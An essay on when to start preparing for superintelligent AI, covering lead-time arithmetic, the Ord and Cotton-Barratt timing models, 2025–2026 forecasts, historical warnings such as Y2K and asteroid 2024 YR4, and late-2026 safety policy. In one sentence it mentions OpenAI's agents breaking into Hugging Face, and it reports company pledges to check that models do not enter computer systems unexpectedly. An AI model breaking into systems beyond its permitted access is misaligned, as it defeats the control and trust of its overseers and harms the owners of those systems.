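Szilard complained in 1935 that people would call precautions premature until it was too late to take them. To judge whether a precaution is premature, you need to know two things, the date on which the danger arrives and the lead time. Work has to start no later than this:

latest start = arrival date − lead time

If the aliens land in fifty years and Earth needs sixty to prepare, humanity is already ten years late. If Earth needs only five, it can wait forty-five years without losing anything. A distant date alone therefore justifies neither haste nor delay, because either conclusion also needs a premise about how long preparation takes. With the aliens, most listeners assume without noticing that it takes a long time, because nobody imagines getting a planet ready for a superior civilisation in a few months.

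### The asteroid and Mars

Russell puts the rule in words in his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, and asks whether people would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He expects a worldwide emergency project instead, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

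Starting in 2068 would plainly be too late, since it leaves only one year before the asteroid arrives, but the example doesn't show that 2040 would be too late. Russell's case for starting at once depends on the reason he gives, that the lead time is unknown. If engineers knew that deflecting the asteroid took exactly fifteen years, they could wait until 2054, and might prefer to, because they would have better rockets by then.

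Russell was answering Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, who had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replies with the rule about lead time. He also calls the analogy false, because hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while researchers already devote huge resources to making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

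The two Martian problems also differ in when someone has to solve them. Overpopulation would build up over generations, and the settlers could see it growing and respond, so Ng is right that nobody needs to start on it now. A lack of air would kill the settlers on the first day, so someone has to deal with it before the ship leaves. Ng's comparison works only if the problems of superintelligent AI would also build up slowly enough for people to respond, and a distant arrival date doesn't show that they would.

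Nobody has a good estimate of how long it takes to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that it was still unsolved. Very few people worked on the problem for most of those 56 years.

### Certain and uncertain arrival dates

Suppose preparation takes exactly twenty years and is useless until finished. If the aliens will certainly arrive in year 50, work can wait until year 30. Now suppose they are equally likely to arrive at any time from year 10 to year 50. Work that starts today will be finished in year 20, in time for arrivals in thirty of the forty possible years.

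| Work starts | Work is ready | Arrival certain in year 50 | Arrival at any time from year 10 to year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 20 | In time | 75% chance of being in time |
| Year 10 | Year 30 | In time | 50% |
| Year 20 | Year 40 | In time | 25% |
| Year 30 | Year 50 | Just in time | 0% |

In the uncertain case, the average arrival date is year 30. A planner who subtracts the lead time from that average starts in year 10 and fails half the time. Each year of delay, beginning with the first, lowers the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, whereas with a certain date the first thirty years of delay don't lower it at all. A planner who wanted a 90% chance of success would have to be ready by year 14, and so should have started six years ago.

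The alien analogy leaves out the uncertainty about how soon advanced AI could arrive. Russell's email gives a range of thirty to fifty years, so humanity has at least thirty years to prepare. If preparation takes twenty years, humanity could ignore the email for ten and still be ready for the earliest possible landing. Nobody can guarantee that much time before advanced AI arrives, and the chance of an early arrival makes early work urgent.

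Uncertainty about how long preparation takes has the same effect. Suppose the aliens are certain to arrive in year 50, but preparation could take anywhere from 20 to 60 years, with every length equally likely. Starting now again succeeds 75% of the time, starting in year 10 succeeds 50% and starting in year 20 succeeds 25%. Harris relied on this uncertainty when he told his audience that nobody knows how long it takes to create the conditions for building such a machine safely. His fixed date of fifty years can support early work only when combined with that uncertainty.

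If the arrival could come at any time between year 2 and year 12, a twenty-year programme will finish at least eight years too late even if it starts today, so only a shorter lead time or a later arrival would help.

| Lead time | Postponement of arrival | Chance of being in time, starting now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | None | 0% |
| 20 years | 8 years | 0% |
| 20 years | 10 years | 20% |
| 10 years | None | 20% |
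| 10 years | 5 years | 70% |
| 5 years | None | 70% |

Shortening the programme by a year closes the eight-year gap by exactly as much as a year's postponement does. If unfinished work is useless, neither helps until the two together close the whole gap, which is discouraging for anyone who can win only a short delay. But that assumption makes the figures too bleak, because half a sea wall still keeps out some floods. People who expect to run out of time can begin with the parts that are useful by themselves.

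### The objection that early work is wasted

The examples also assume that work done today is as useful as work done later. Sceptics deny this, because nobody yet knows what superintelligent AI will look like, and people may now be preparing for the wrong kind of machine. An engineer who wrote safety rules in 1935 for Szilard's beryllium and carbon chain reaction would have wasted most of the effort, though any rules based on the idea of a critical size would still have applied.

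Toby Ord took the objection seriously in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which the Global Priorities Project published in 2014. An existential risk threatens to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Ord calls the difficulty nearsightedness. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may discover that some other risk was more pressing, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

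Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. Correcting a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organisation keep helping for as long as people use them. Recruitment and fundraising can multiply the people and money available later. Ord thinks an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, and that money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades.

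Ord also considered what he called serial depth. Some research has stages that must follow one another, just as builders must put up the ninth storey of a skyscraper before the tenth, so extra people or money can't make up for a late start. He was least certain of this factor, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

In 2014 he recommended mostly general preparation for the next decade, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He based this on surveys in which the median dates for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, 25 to 35 years away. His argument supports much of the sceptics' point about technical research, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, since the resources that people build up early can go to whatever problem turns out to matter.

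Readers defended early research. One wrote that a movement needs something to gather around, and that talking about doing research attracts people who like to talk about research. Ord had already allowed for some early research, to win academic credibility and to find out whether a risk is real. A reader also argued that early work makes up a larger share of the total if AI arrives in ten years than if it arrives in fifty. Another answered that this advantage cancels out, because whoever solves the easy problems leaves harder ones for everyone else. That answer is right only if the arrival date is known. When the date is uncertain, early work has an advantage because work done today counts whenever AI arrives, whereas work done in year 20 is useless if AI arrived in year 10.

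### Cotton-Barratt's model

Cotton-Barratt (2015) based a model on the same point in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He compared "AI soon", in which people would first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within twenty years, with "AI later", in which they would first have to do so in twenty to seventy years. He left out longer waits because current work probably matters less in those cases.

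The value of a little extra work on either problem is the chance of facing that problem multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. To estimate how likely extra work is to succeed, Cotton-Barratt assumed that people have very little idea how hard the problem is. The chance of success then grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so going from ten researchers to twenty helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more researcher adds about a hundred times as much in a field of ten as in a field of 1,000. The value v of a little extra work is therefore proportional to

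p × n / r

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be (Ord's nearsightedness), and r is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the solution. AI soon is less likely, but it also leaves much less time for anyone to work on it.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues, eight for the probabilities and five for each of the other quantities.

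| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the solution is needed, later to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Using the median estimates, extra work to prepare for AI that arrives soon is worth 3.3 times as much as extra work to prepare for AI that arrives later (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though the early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

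This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't change how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he also built a growth model with the opposite assumption. In it, work on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who raises the total by 1% today also raises every future total by 1%. With logarithmic returns, that 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the ratio depends only on the probabilities and the work done so far. It becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the scenario where AI arrives later about one and a half times as valuable as work on the scenario where it arrives sooner.

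Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that both kinds of work have similar value, and that there is a weak case for paying more attention to AI soon. The case is weak because the result depends heavily on the estimates used. Together, the lowest estimates in the table reduce the first ratio from 3.3 to 0.12, and the highest raise it to 153. The logarithm is also an assumption, and he warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the results.

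Cotton-Barratt's answer to the objection about unknown machines is more robust than his numbers. People who prepare for an early arrival can assume a particular kind of AI and try to solve that case, instead of looking for a solution that covers every case. Many of them will guess wrong. He suspected that this discourages people more than it should, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1% chance will very probably look foolish at the end.

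Funders face the same choice about when to spend their money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, concluded that they should probably be spending more now. It estimated that the money available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, grew 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Money growing that fast doubles in a little over two years, which is a serious reason to save it. But one of the article's two example funders was the FTX Foundation, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022.

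### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought AI was between four and five times as likely to arrive later as to arrive soon. Forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier, though they still disagree by decades.

AI Impacts runs the longest series of surveys, which question researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the fourth round, which was conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, respondents gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, whereas Bostrom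 had once complained that the predicted date recedes by a year every year.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, says forecasters have tended to place human-level AI fifteen to twenty-five years ahead whenever they were asked. Eighteen years falls within that range, so the estimate may partly reflect habit. But the 2016 respondents gave 45 years, so habit can't explain the whole change. The wording of the question also matters a great deal, since the researchers gave an even chance of automating all occupations by 2098, 56 years later than for all tasks. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented.

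A median also leaves out the early part of the spread, which determines when work must start. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 50% chance by 2047 but a 10% chance by 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. They were predicting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. The standard for AGI is also high. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction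 of "AGI 2027", which gives no definition and will be hard to score.

An easier definition brings the date much closer. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them think AGI already exists, if AGI means doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 12.7% said superintelligence might take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5% of Etzioni's respondents in 2016. The samples differ and the newer one is small, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but its direction agrees with the larger surveys.

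The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the earliest dates and has changed them most often. It became known in 2025 for a scenario called *AI 2027*. By that December, its new model forecast an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened slightly again by August.

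A much larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of AI causing a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Such a large miss is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of the model's forecasts for 2027 too.

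However, its mistake was in the usual direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd says that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen would have worked well. That is a reason to give some weight to the people closest to the work, even though they have an interest in the answer. They expect more than outsiders do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (October 2026) reported that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

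### How "thirty to fifty years" compares

When Russell said "thirty to fifty years" at Dulwich in November 2013, that meant 2043 to 2063. As a forecast from 2013, the phrase still agrees fairly well with the big surveys, since AI Impacts' 2042 falls just before that window and the expert panel's 2050 falls inside it. A speaker who repeats it in December 2026 means 2056 to 2076, which is later than every median above from 2023 onwards, except the one for automating all occupations. These surveys mostly concern human-level AI, and superintelligent AI could take longer, but the AI Futures Project expects very little time between the two.

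Suppose that making AI safe takes twenty years and that the work starts today and finishes at the end of 2046. By the expert panel's median, it has slightly better than even odds of finishing in time, and by AI Impacts' median, slightly worse. If the AI Futures Project is right, it has almost no chance. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. On his numbers, the twenty-year programme has less than a 25% chance of finishing in time, while an eight-year programme would have about an even chance.

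Alexander also expects a delay between when AI can do those jobs and when it does even half of them, with a 50% chance that the delay lasts less than ten years. People who worry about unemployment could use that time to prepare, but anyone who fears losing control of a system inside the company that built it would need to be ready by the time AI can do the jobs.

Newer forecasts also change the result of Cotton-Barratt's comparison. If "soon" means the next twenty years from today, AI Impacts' researchers give it more than an even chance, so the probability ratio is above 1 instead of 0.22. With his other medians unchanged, work that assumes AI will arrive soon is worth at least fifteen times as much as work that assumes it will arrive later in the model of direct value, and at least three times as much in the growth model. The other medians are eleven years old and need updating too, but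 the two models no longer give opposite results.

Advanced AI may not arrive early, so plans should also work if it takes longer. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks plans should work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had similarly suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival. Mowshowitz wrote that he had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and that people need more time.

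## Whether people act on a warning with a date

People who use the alien analogy accuse their audience of inconsistency for staying calm about AI when it would rush to prepare for aliens. Nobody has tested that prediction about how people would behave, which Russell summed up at Dulwich as "pandemonium". But governments and companies have received real warnings of trouble some years ahead, and their responses are better evidence than a guess about aliens.

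### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so 1967 became 67. From 1 January 2000, programs that worked out ages by subtraction would give the age of somebody born in 1967 as minus 67. The American computer scientist Bob Bemer warned of this in print in 1971, 29 years ahead, but almost nobody acted. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, got far more attention in September 1993 with a *Computerworld* article headed "Doomsday 2000", but most large organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the decade. In February 1998, less than two years before the deadline, President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American effort.

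The year 2000 was as certain a date as a warning can have, so the long delay in fixing computer programs casts some doubt on the idea that people would act promptly on the alien notice. Some of the delay was sensible. Managers in the 1970s expected to replace their programs well before 2000, and a repair that takes three or four years doesn't need to start 29 years early. But many of the old programs stayed in use, and companies that had put off the repair ended up competing for the same programmers.

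The repair was tedious but well understood. Programmers searched for every date, then either lengthened the year to four digits or added a rule, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. Each organisation had its own reason to pay for the repair, because it would lose business if its programs failed. The US Department of Commerce estimated in November 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001. The consultancy Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion.

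Very little went wrong on the day. One of the worst failures came to light months later in Sheffield. A hospital laboratory's software had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so the laboratory had wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still disagree about whether the year 2000 computer repairs were worth the money, because there would have been few failures whether the repairs had worked or the threat had been exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was wasted. Italy and other countries that started late and spent little had about as few failures as the United States, and so did small businesses that had done almost nothing. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led year 2000 work for the consultancy Deloitte, replied to such critics that engineers had found and fixed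 many serious faults. Late starters also relied less on computers and could buy software that American suppliers had already corrected. Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that the last part of the spending achieved little, but much weaker evidence against the repairs to banks and telephone networks, because the late starters benefited from those too.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. Astronomers calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032, which gave eight years' notice. NASA's estimate of the probability of an impact passed 1% a month after the discovery and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. By 24 February it had fallen to 0.004%.

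A probability that climbs and then collapses sounds like a blunder, but it is what the method normally produces for an asteroid that passes close by. Astronomers know only roughly where the asteroid will be on the day, so its possible positions form a long strip across space. If every position is equally likely and Earth lies in the strip, the chance of a hit is roughly Earth's width divided by the strip's length:

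12,700 km / 410,000 km ≈ 3.1%

New observations shorten the strip. If they halve it and Earth is still inside, the chance of an impact doubles to 6.2%. Once Earth falls outside, the chance drops to almost nothing.

The response followed rules that space agencies had agreed about a decade earlier, after a United Nations recommendation. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a formal notice when an object wider than ten metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and it issued one on 29 January 2025. A second body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, considers whether to send a spacecraft if the object is over 50 metres wide. Its members met in Vienna within days and decided that it was too early to recommend a mission. NASA had already tested one technique they could consider in 2022, when it crashed a probe into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, at a cost of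 roughly $325 million.

Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid 2024 YR4 because it might still hit the Moon, and by June 2025 they put the chance at 4.3%. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026, NASA ruled out a lunar impact as well and expected the asteroid to pass about 21,000 km above the Moon's surface.

This is the closest real case to Russell's imaginary asteroid of 2069, which he expected to prompt a worldwide emergency project. The actual response was much calmer, mostly extra telescope time and a few meetings, which was right for a 3% chance that further observations would soon settle. Nobody had to argue about whether 1% was enough to justify action, because the agencies had chosen that threshold before they knew which asteroid it would apply to. But the case doesn't show how much governments would have spent if the probability had kept rising.

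### Climate change

Scientists warned about climate change much earlier than about either of these. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Science advisers told President Johnson about the danger in 1965, and in 1979 an American panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 1992 governments agreed on a United Nations convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, and nearly every country has since joined it.

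These warnings had no single date. The damage grows with every tonne that people emit, so there is no New Year's Day by which the work has to be finished, and one more year of delay never looks decisive. The cost also falls on the people who must act, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, and that the country would have suffered 2% of the damage. It pays $50 to save itself $4. If all countries make the same cut, the world gains $200 for every $50 it spends, but each of them would do better still if only the others made it. (These figures are invented.)

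The response to warnings about climate change has been large but late. The International Energy Agency expected investment in clean energy to reach about $2.2 trillion in 2025, twice the investment in fossil fuels. Action has reduced the expected warming. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. But emissions were still rising more than thirty years after governments formally accepted the warning. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2024.

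Dafoe and Russell cited climate change against Etzioni to show that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention. The history of climate change supports them on what people ought to do. But it weakens the alien analogy's suggestion that people would act on a dated warning, because it shows that they can believe a warning and still respond slowly when the response is expensive.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. That warning had no single date either, and the remedy needed worldwide agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. The gases were easier to replace than coal and oil were in 1992, because a small number of companies made them and could develop affordable substitutes.

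### Plans for a message from extraterrestrials

Some plans exist for an alien message. The International Academy of Astronautics, a society of space scientists and engineers, adopted a declaration of principles for researchers in 1989 and revised it in 2010. Under the declaration, a researcher who finds a possible signal should first try to verify it with colleagues elsewhere. If they confirm it, they should tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until a broadly representative international body, such as the United Nations, has agreed. In 2022 the academy set up a group to revise the declaration again, partly because rumours now spread so fast online. Members of the group described a new draft in 2025.

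The declaration is voluntary and binds no government. It deals with a faint signal from far away, which would leave plenty of time for discussion, and doesn't cover how to prepare for visitors. If Russell's email came, researchers who followed the declaration would check that it was genuine and then deliberately not answer. To the aliens, this might look the same as the out-of-office reply, even though the researchers would be staying silent out of caution.

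### When warnings led to action

| Warning | Notice | Certainty | Who had to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | 29 years from the first printed warning, 6 from the famous one | Date certain, severity disputed | Every organisation, on its own programs | About $100 billion of American spending; few failures |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | 8 years | 3.1% at its peak | Astronomers and space agencies | A formal notice and more observations; no impact expected |
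| Climate change | Decades | Warming well established, no single date | All large economies | Trillions of dollars; emissions up by about two-thirds since 1990 |
| Message from aliens | Unknown | No message so far | Researchers, then governments | A voluntary declaration; no plan for an arrival |

Greater certainty didn't bring faster action. Space agencies responded within days once the chance of an impact passed 1%, while governments took decades to act on a problem their own scientists were sure about. Having a date helped with the year 2000 problem, but mainly once the date was close. It seems to have mattered more that somebody knew what to do next and that the people paying for the work would benefit from it. These few well-known cases are not a representative sample, so they can't show how much each feature contributed.

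These features make it hard to predict how people would respond to the aliens. The arrival has a date and threatens everyone, but nobody would know what to do about it. Advanced AI has no agreed date, its risks have no known fix, and the companies that would have to slow down are making money from it. It resembles climate change more than it resembles an asteroid, so a slow response to AI would be normal human behaviour. That weakens the accusation of inconsistency, but being slow to act on other threats doesn't excuse the delay.

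### "Humanity returned to the office"

Russell himself has said that the out-of-office joke is out of date. In March 2023 he and more than 30,000 other people signed an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. No major laboratory paused, but he told TIME that "at the end of March, humanity returned to the office", because the letter and other scientists' warnings had made governments willing to listen. In the same interview he said it now seemed much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone worked out how to make it safe. The two remarks are consistent, since listening to a warning is only the first step in responding to it.

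Ten years earlier, when Russell spoke at Dulwich in 2013, MIRI was one of the few organisations working on the problem. Its *2013 in Review* describes workshops meant partly to find researchers it could hire full-time. MIRI modelled them on a one-week workshop in November 2012 with four participants.

Reliable spending figures start a year later, in 2014. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work that year and together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Hawking, Russell and their co-authors were therefore right when they complained in 2014 that little serious research was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had the equivalent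 of three or four full-time safety researchers. The totals cover only groups that explicitly worked on the risk from superintelligent machines, and leave out mainstream computer science that might have helped. Part of the growth also came from researchers moving to companies that paid higher salaries, which increased spending more than the amount of work.

Nobody has published an equally careful total for 2026, but one grant shows how much funding has grown. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, runs on a grant of $36 million. That is about twenty times what the whole field spent in 2014, though the grant may cover several years. The funding is also vulnerable, as the headline suggests, because much of the next round depends on AI companies'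 shares selling well.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that there are about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work, compared with an estimated 400 in 2022. McAleese used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, but his final figure for each organisation was an intuitive guess. One reader noted that he had repeatedly revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the technical researchers.

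Another reader worried that safety was falling behind. In McAleese's model, technical safety staff grew 21% a year, while the reader estimated that the staff who make AI more capable grew 30 to 40%. But the model understates safety's growth because it assumes that every organisation was always as large as it was in 2025, which inflates the early numbers. A third reader remembered at most 30 people doing technical safety research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Growth from 30 to 600 in ten years is 35% a year, so the safety field may have roughly kept pace in percentage terms. The absolute gap would still have widened greatly, because the companies started out much larger.

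### Governments and companies in late 2026

No government had an institute for testing advanced AI in 2013. Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States has an equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, about 8,100 times the American institute's annual budget.

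The two governments also disagree about the danger. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all countries to accept that people must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how developers manage the risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. It mentions another £500 million from the Budget, but that money has to cover cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing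 frontier AI.

His administration has nevertheless asked companies for specific commitments. On 3 December its AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are also to announce by then how they will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

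These deadlines are short and apply to named companies, unlike those in most climate agreements. But a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the underlying accord nonbinding. A company could also meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor had not yet examined anything.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow improvements to their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on overall progress. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian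 states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this a substantial concession because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

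The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and adds that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly. A six-week pause gains only a few days because Anthropic stops just one training run and continues its other research. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a pause can be expensive for a company and still hardly change when the technology arrives.

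Waiting periods would achieve more. Amodei proposes that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Lifland's median estimates are:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
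| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that the 60-day rule would delay superintelligent AI by about four months and the 14-day rule by 37 days. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both figures assume that companies keep to the rule throughout, and the 60-day figure also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. They also point out that Amodei wrote in his September essay of gaining an extra year or two.

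### Neglected or merely small

There is a strong case that people no longer neglect the risk, at least in the sense that they pay attention to it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow development if that becomes necessary. In October he collected American polls in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. In one, nearly eight in ten people favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and in another, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Soares used to struggle to interest lawmakers, but his meeting in Washington with one member of Congress grew as about six came through to ask how much time was left and what to do.

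People give up nothing by answering a pollster, though, and Mowshowitz doubts that the shift would be as large after correcting for how little most people think about the subject. Even after a surge of interest, voters ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

The opposing argument is that the safety effort is small compared with the work it is supposed to keep up with. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called investment in such jobs close to a rounding error beside the money spent on more powerful systems. Her estimate is rough, and McAleese's 1,100 people would fill several flights. Even that is far fewer than the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people at its height and whose engineers knew what a successful Moon landing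 would look like. McAleese answered such comparisons by saying that a few thousand talented people have solved major technical problems before. That is true, but nobody knows whether making AI safe is a problem that so few people can solve.

Lifland's objection is more about time than staff. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that this requires an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. Amodei seems to expect that careful companies and domestic law could achieve most of what is needed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". The measures of late 2026 are a respectable start if Amodei is right about how hard the problem is, but if Lifland is right, they provide months of delay when years are needed.

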